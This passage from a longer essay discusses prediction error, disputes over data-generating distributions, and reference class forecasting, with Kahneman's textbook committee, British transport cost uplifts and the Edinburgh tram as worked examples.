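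Newer models have done better on a different task. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) further trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on the life histories of about 65,000 Germans, written as text. Given part of someone's history, the model correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at that event in 35.3% of cases, compared with 15.0% for the best other method, which used decision trees. For the event alone, the figures were 61.6% and 58.2%, so most of the gain was in the timing. The task is easier than the Challenge in one way, because some events almost determine the next, as when someone starts military service and later finishes it.

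Even so, if a new method does better with the same recorded histories, part of the old methods' error must have been learning error. Without such an improvement, the remaining error could be of either kind.

### Is there a true distribution behind the data?

The formula for irreducible error compares each person with everyone who has the same features. With 12,942 answers for each family, probably no two families in the Challenge match. If so, each child is in a group of one and the group's average is the child's own grade, so the irreducible error is zero and all the error is learning error. Lundberg and colleagues avoid this by averaging over an infinite population, where Bella would have infinitely many counterparts with identical records. Statisticians usually express the same idea by assuming that a true probability distribution generates the data and fixes the probability of every outcome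 for every set of features.

Höltgen and Williamson (2024) reject this assumption in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*. The distribution could instead summarise an actual population, but then someone has to choose the population and the period. Suppose only three people among millions share a very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default on a loan. On this reading, the true probability of default for that profile would be 2/3, yet a sensible bank would not turn down the next such applicant. One or two more cases could also change the figure substantially.

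The choice of period matters even with very large datasets. Höltgen and Williamson trained models to predict income in the four largest US states, using either the latest year of data or the latest four years. The two versions were about equally accurate, but around 10% of their predictions differed by at least 10%.

The main argument for a true distribution is that it explains how learning from data can work at all. Höltgen and Williamson respond with a version of the standard theorem that needs neither a true distribution nor probabilities. It counts all the ways of picking a training group from a finite set of people. If the training group is large and the candidate rules are not too flexible, then for the great majority of these ways, every rule's error rate in the training group is close to its error rate among everyone else.

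They also think the assumption does harm, because it makes a model look like a measurement. Austria's public employment service defended a model for allocating job training by saying that its scores followed "the real chances on the labour market as far as possible". If there are no real chances to follow, the designers still have to defend their choice of features, years and outcome, even when the average error is low. Höltgen and Williamson make a similar complaint about the reconciliation procedure. Its guarantee holds however many features a model uses, but only because the mathematics allows the same people to turn up again. It doesn't guarantee better predictions for someone whose profile has never appeared before.

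The usual reply is that the distribution is an idealisation, like a frictionless surface in physics. People can use the formula without believing that Bella has endless counterparts, and the assumption makes many results easier to prove. Höltgen and Williamson accept this for gambling devices, whose frequencies are stable. They object to it for social life, where patterns change between years and places, because assuming a stable source hides the changes that users most need to check for.

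The two sides expect almost the same results on large, stable populations, and their error bounds coincide as the population grows without limit. They differ over unusual people. Someone who takes the distribution literally should expect good models to converge on one probability for each profile as records accumulate. Höltgen and Williamson would expect models to go on disagreeing about rare profiles, because few people may ever share them. The income results fit their view, but a defender of the true distribution can always say that it changed from one year to the next, so data alone can't refute the idea. For the Challenge, where every family was probably unique, the finite view has the advantage of requiring modellers to name the families and years a prediction is meant to cover.

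A true probability should also exist before anyone makes a forecast, but acting on a forecast can change the outcome. Narayanan and Salganik give the example of a bank that charges risky borrowers more interest, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank charges a high rate to anyone whose forecast is above 15%, and that a certain group of borrowers defaults 20% of the time at the high rate and 10% of the time at the low one. A forecast of 20% would lead the bank to charge them the high rate, and a forecast of 10% would lead it to charge the low one, so either forecast would be calibrated for the same people and from the same records.

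## Forecasting a project that has never been done before

The bank in that example could at least count what earlier borrowers had done. People attempting something for the first time have no record of their own, so they usually forecast from their plan. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a committee he set up in the 1970s to write a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, it had an outline, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked each member to write down how long the textbook would take to finish, and the answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

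He then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox recalled that about 40% of them had never finished, and that the others had taken between seven and ten years. He also thought Kahneman's team was slightly below average. The members talked for a few minutes and carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later, but by then the ministry had lost interest, and nobody ever used it.

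### Inside and outside views

Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the committee's way of forecasting, reasoning from the details of the project, the inside view. The outside view starts from the outcomes of similar projects. Fox already knew the record of such projects when he wrote down his own estimate of about two years, so he had adequate information but hadn't used that part of it.

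The members had extrapolated from the first chapters, which were easier than the rest. They also couldn't foresee the divorces, illnesses and mix-ups with officials that held up the work. Each setback is unlikely, but many are possible in a long project. If there are 20 possible setbacks, each independent and with a 5% probability, the probability of at least one is 64%.

Kahneman says a forecaster should start from the record of similar teams, then adjust for what is special about the case. But Fox gave that record from memory. In an earlier account, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, Kahneman gives the failure rate as "an even chance" instead of 40%. He also says that the outside forecast's accuracy was "surely a fluke" and isn't evidence for the method. That evidence has to come from many projects.

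### Turning past overruns into a budget

The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg describes reference class forecasting in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). The forecaster picks a class of similar past projects, records how far each went over its estimate, and places the new project in that distribution. Flyvbjerg wants the class to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, the same compromise as Reichenbach's narrowest-class rule. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that finding the right class "involves both art and science".

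Britain's transport department adopted the method in 2004. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi sorted projects into categories within which the risk of overruns looked statistically similar. Of 172 completed roads, 80% had cost at most 32% more than estimated. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget therefore add an "uplift" of 32% to their estimate, so a road estimated at £100 million gets a budget of £132 million. Planners who accept an even chance add 15%.

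The category a project is placed in affects how much is added to its budget. A guided bus on wheels counted as a road project and needed a 32% uplift to its cost estimate for 80% certainty of staying within budget, but a guided bus on tracks counted as rail and needed 57%.

The consultants Ove Arup first used the uplifts in October 2004, on a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk, for a total of about £320 million. With the rail uplifts, the project needed a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it and £400 million for an 80% chance.

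In 2020 the consultancy Oxford Global Projects recalculated the uplifts using data from many more projects, in *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals*.

| Class of past projects | Number | Uplift for 50% certainty | Uplift for 80% certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads, 2004 | 172 | 15% | 32% |
| Roads, 2020 | 977 | 16% | 47% |
| British roads only, 2020 | 202 | 18% | 37% |
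| Rail, 2004 | 46 | 40% | 57% |
| Rail, 2020 | 355 | 19% | 60% |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2004 | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Bridges and tunnels, 2020 | 117 | 20% | 62% |
| British bridges and tunnels only, 2020 | 6 | 51% | 107% |

With the 2020 rail figures, the Edinburgh tram line would have needed a budget of only about £303 million for an even chance of avoiding an overrun, less than its promoters had allowed. Both calculations use the same plans for the tram, and the only difference is that the 2020 one includes more railways. A modified version of the line opened in 2014 and cost about £628 million in 2004 prices, far above any of these budgets. But even if the class fits, one project in five should exceed a budget set to give an 80% chance of avoiding an overrun.

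A British bridge estimated at £100 million needs a budget of £162 million for 80% certainty of staying within it if the reference class is worldwide, and £207 million if the class is British. The 2020 report recommends the worldwide class on the grounds that fewer than 20 projects are too few and that a test found no significant difference between British and foreign bridges and tunnels. For roads, it recommends a British class; one test found no significant difference in costs, but three others found a clear one. De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), in *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*, judged the analysis rigorous on the whole, but wanted better evidence that 20 to 30 projects are enough and warned that small samples can hide real differences.

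The past estimates must also come from the same stage of planning. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) finds that the uplift for 80% certainty falls from 44% to 34% and then to 14% as engineers define a project more fully. At the last stage the median project costs about 1% less than its estimate, so the inside view is quite good by then.

### Has the method improved estimates?

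*Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) looked at 39 large British transport projects approved by the government after 2003 and finished before 2019. On average they went 5% over budget, compared with 38% in a Treasury review of 50 earlier projects.

This comparison has its own reference class problem. The Treasury reviewed large public projects of several kinds, whereas 35 of Park's 39 were roads, which tend to overrun less. Park's budgets also include the allowance for risk. Flyvbjerg's older roads cost 20.4% more than their estimates on average. If the newer roads had exceeded their estimates by as much, but had budgets 15% larger than those estimates, their average overrun would have been 1.204/1.15 − 1, or 4.7%, which matches Park's figure for roads. This suggests that the uplift made the budgets more realistic without making the roads cheaper, which is all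 the method is meant to do.

Park also checked whether projects stayed within budget as often as intended. In Britain, where the target was 50%, 62% did. If the true rate were 50%, a result at least that high would occur by chance about one time in ten. In the United States, where planners used computer simulations instead and aimed for 70%, only 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget. If the true rate were 70%, a result that low would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. However, the two countries may differ in more than their forecasting methods.

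Even in Britain, individual results ranged from 58% under budget to 176% over. Park's data also leave out cancelled projects, just as a similar record for school textbooks would omit the 40% of teams that gave up.

*The Processes of Public Megaproject Cost Estimation* concludes that reference class forecasting does not produce more accurate estimates, based on a Danish project worth 23.6 billion kroner that missed its objectives. Rigsrevisionen (2017), the Danish national auditor, reported that the project's new railway signals would be up to three years late. But one failure is weak evidence against a method that is only claimed to be right on average.

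*Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 61 articles. Most of the comparisons it describes favour reference class forecasting, but a study of Icelandic transport projects found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because estimates there were already fairly accurate. Critics also dispute how much bias contributes to cost overruns. In *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, Andalib and Mills report that Swedish estimates at the final approval stage are usually close to the final cost, and they credit a system in which the government can cancel a project at three successive stages. Where estimators are not biased, adding an uplift based on biased projects elsewhere would make their budgets less accurate.

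The uplift may also change the behaviour it corrects for. Planners who expect an official to add 32% can submit a lower estimate, and contractors may spend a reserve because it is available. Past overruns would then predict new ones poorly, much as Venn's insurance tables became unreliable once customers could choose between them.

### When nobody has fixed the class

British road planners rarely argue about the reference class, because the department chose it in advance. In 2009, a member of an online forum about rational thinking proposed judging disputed claims in a similar way, by the record of claims like them. Mainstream scientists are usually right and their contrarian critics usually wrong, so anyone who classes climate science as mainstream science should trust it. But the member also saw that someone could instead class it with highly politicised science, or with scientific predictions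 of doom, and claim a much worse record. Other members objected that evolution and vaccine safety are politicised too, so the record of that class depends on which examples one lists.

Another member called such arguments "reference class tennis" and advised people to examine the causes of the thing itself instead of comparing it with other things. For example, we can judge from a bear's claws and habits that it is dangerous, without deciding whether to class it with land mammals, most of which are harmless, or with large predators, most of which are not. But Kahneman's committee also examined the thing itself, and its forecast was wrong by about six years. Causal reasoning helps when we know the main causes, but the committee knew only how it wrote chapters.

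The post *Multitudinous outside views* (2020), by the forecaster Manheim, shows that many different records can bear on one question. To estimate how long Kim Jong-un will live, we could use the life expectancy of North Korean men, which is 68, or the ages at which his brother, father and grandfather died, which were 46, 70 and 82. We could also use dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, a class with one member. Manheim concludes that "models induce reference classes". A demographer and a political scientist look up different records because they have different ideas about what ends a dictator's life.

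Share prices are an easier case. When a Tesla share cost $1,800, its price over the previous year was little help in forecasting it, because it had been between $200 and $1,000 for 90% of that time. Manheim instead used the prices of options, contracts whose value depends on where traders expect the share to go. In the discussion below the post, Manheim reports that this easily beat forecasters who built their own models from past prices.

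In *The Outside View isn’t magic* (2017), Armstrong argues that the outside view is ordinary learning from data. A forecaster could record the budget, staff and estimated duration of many projects and fit a formula that predicts how long each takes. Choosing a reference class then becomes choosing a model, as Cheng proposed for courts. The outside view helps expose an incomplete model or a human bias, but it adds nothing to a model that explains the data well.

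Armstrong's example is Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a ministry rewards schools for higher test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching better. Someone who knows only that past targets failed would expect every target to fail, but understanding why they failed makes it possible to identify exceptions. For example, a central bank can safely try to raise national income because no single factory gains by falsifying its small share of the total.

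This argument is good where people have tested the model. Cantarelli and colleagues describe research on 420 Turkish buildings in which reference classes gave the best cost forecasts early on and statistical models did better once the design was complete. But governments have to decide whether to build before the design is complete, when the detailed model doesn't exist yet. The committee's members also thought they understood their own project. Without a record of how often such confidence has been justified in other people, a forecaster can't tell whether a detailed model is good.

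### Using several classes

Manheim advises consulting several models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of curriculum teams fail, as do 10% of other projects by the same authors and 60% of other projects for the same ministry. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the combined probability of failure is 35%. Swapping the first and last weights raises it to 41%. This change is much smaller than the effect of choosing a single class, which could give an estimate as low as 10% or as high as 60%.

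The averaged forecast's Brier penalty is never greater than the average penalty of the separate forecasts, as the identity linking disagreement to accuracy implies, but it can be greater than that of the best one. If the classes carry different information, the right answer may lie outside the range of their forecasts, as it did for Alfred at the rodeo.

It is harder to say where the weights should come from. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt that tells a language model to list several classes, estimate a probability for each and weight them by how informative they are about the case. Human forecasters get much the same advice, which leaves them to choose the weights themselves. Past cases can help. Servranckx, Vanhoucke and Aouam (2021) interviewed practitioners to find six properties that make projects similar, then tested classes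 built from them on 52 real projects. Accuracy depended on the number and combination of properties, and each extra property made the classes smaller. Weights learned this way are reasonable for similar projects, but a project unlike any before it has no comparable past cases from which to learn them.

A forecaster can also report the spread, which is 10% to 60% for the committee. All three records lead to the same decision if its members would give up at any risk of failure above 5%, but the choice of record matters if they would give up only above 30%, and they should know that. Höltgen notes that de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage considered such intervals as a way to represent a group that has to decide together. The spread is not a margin of error, though, because someone may have left out the most relevant class.

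### What a score can show

Forecasters who use different reference classes can compare their results with a scoring rule such as the Brier score. Suppose the committee's members gave their project no chance of failure, as their estimates implied, and Fox's record gave it a 40% chance. The book was finished, so the members' penalty is 0 and the outside view's is 0.16. The inside view did better on this question, although its estimate of the completion date was far off.

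The ranking would change over many committees. If 40% of them fail, independently of one another, a forecaster who always says 0% will average a penalty of 0.4, and one who always says 40% will average 0.24. The second forecaster has the lower average penalty whenever more than a fifth of the committees fail.

| Committees | Probability that the 40% forecaster is ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 5 | 66% |
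| 10 | 83% |
| 20 | 95% |

After enough questions, scores can therefore show that one forecaster's method works better than another's. The comparison is fair only if both answer the same questions, since a forecaster who picks easy ones will score well without any skill. Such evidence accumulates slowly for large projects. Park had to look at some 15 years of British transport projects to find 39.

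A long record still wouldn't show that 40% was the right figure for Kahneman's committee, because a forecaster who sorted the committees into finer groups might score better, as the clinic's model with both features did.

A good score also doesn't automatically carry over to a new kind of question. Manheim's success with share prices is a much stronger reason to trust the next forecast about a share than one about a dictator, which Manheim calls a fundamentally hard question. To use a forecaster's record, we have to decide which earlier questions resemble the new one.
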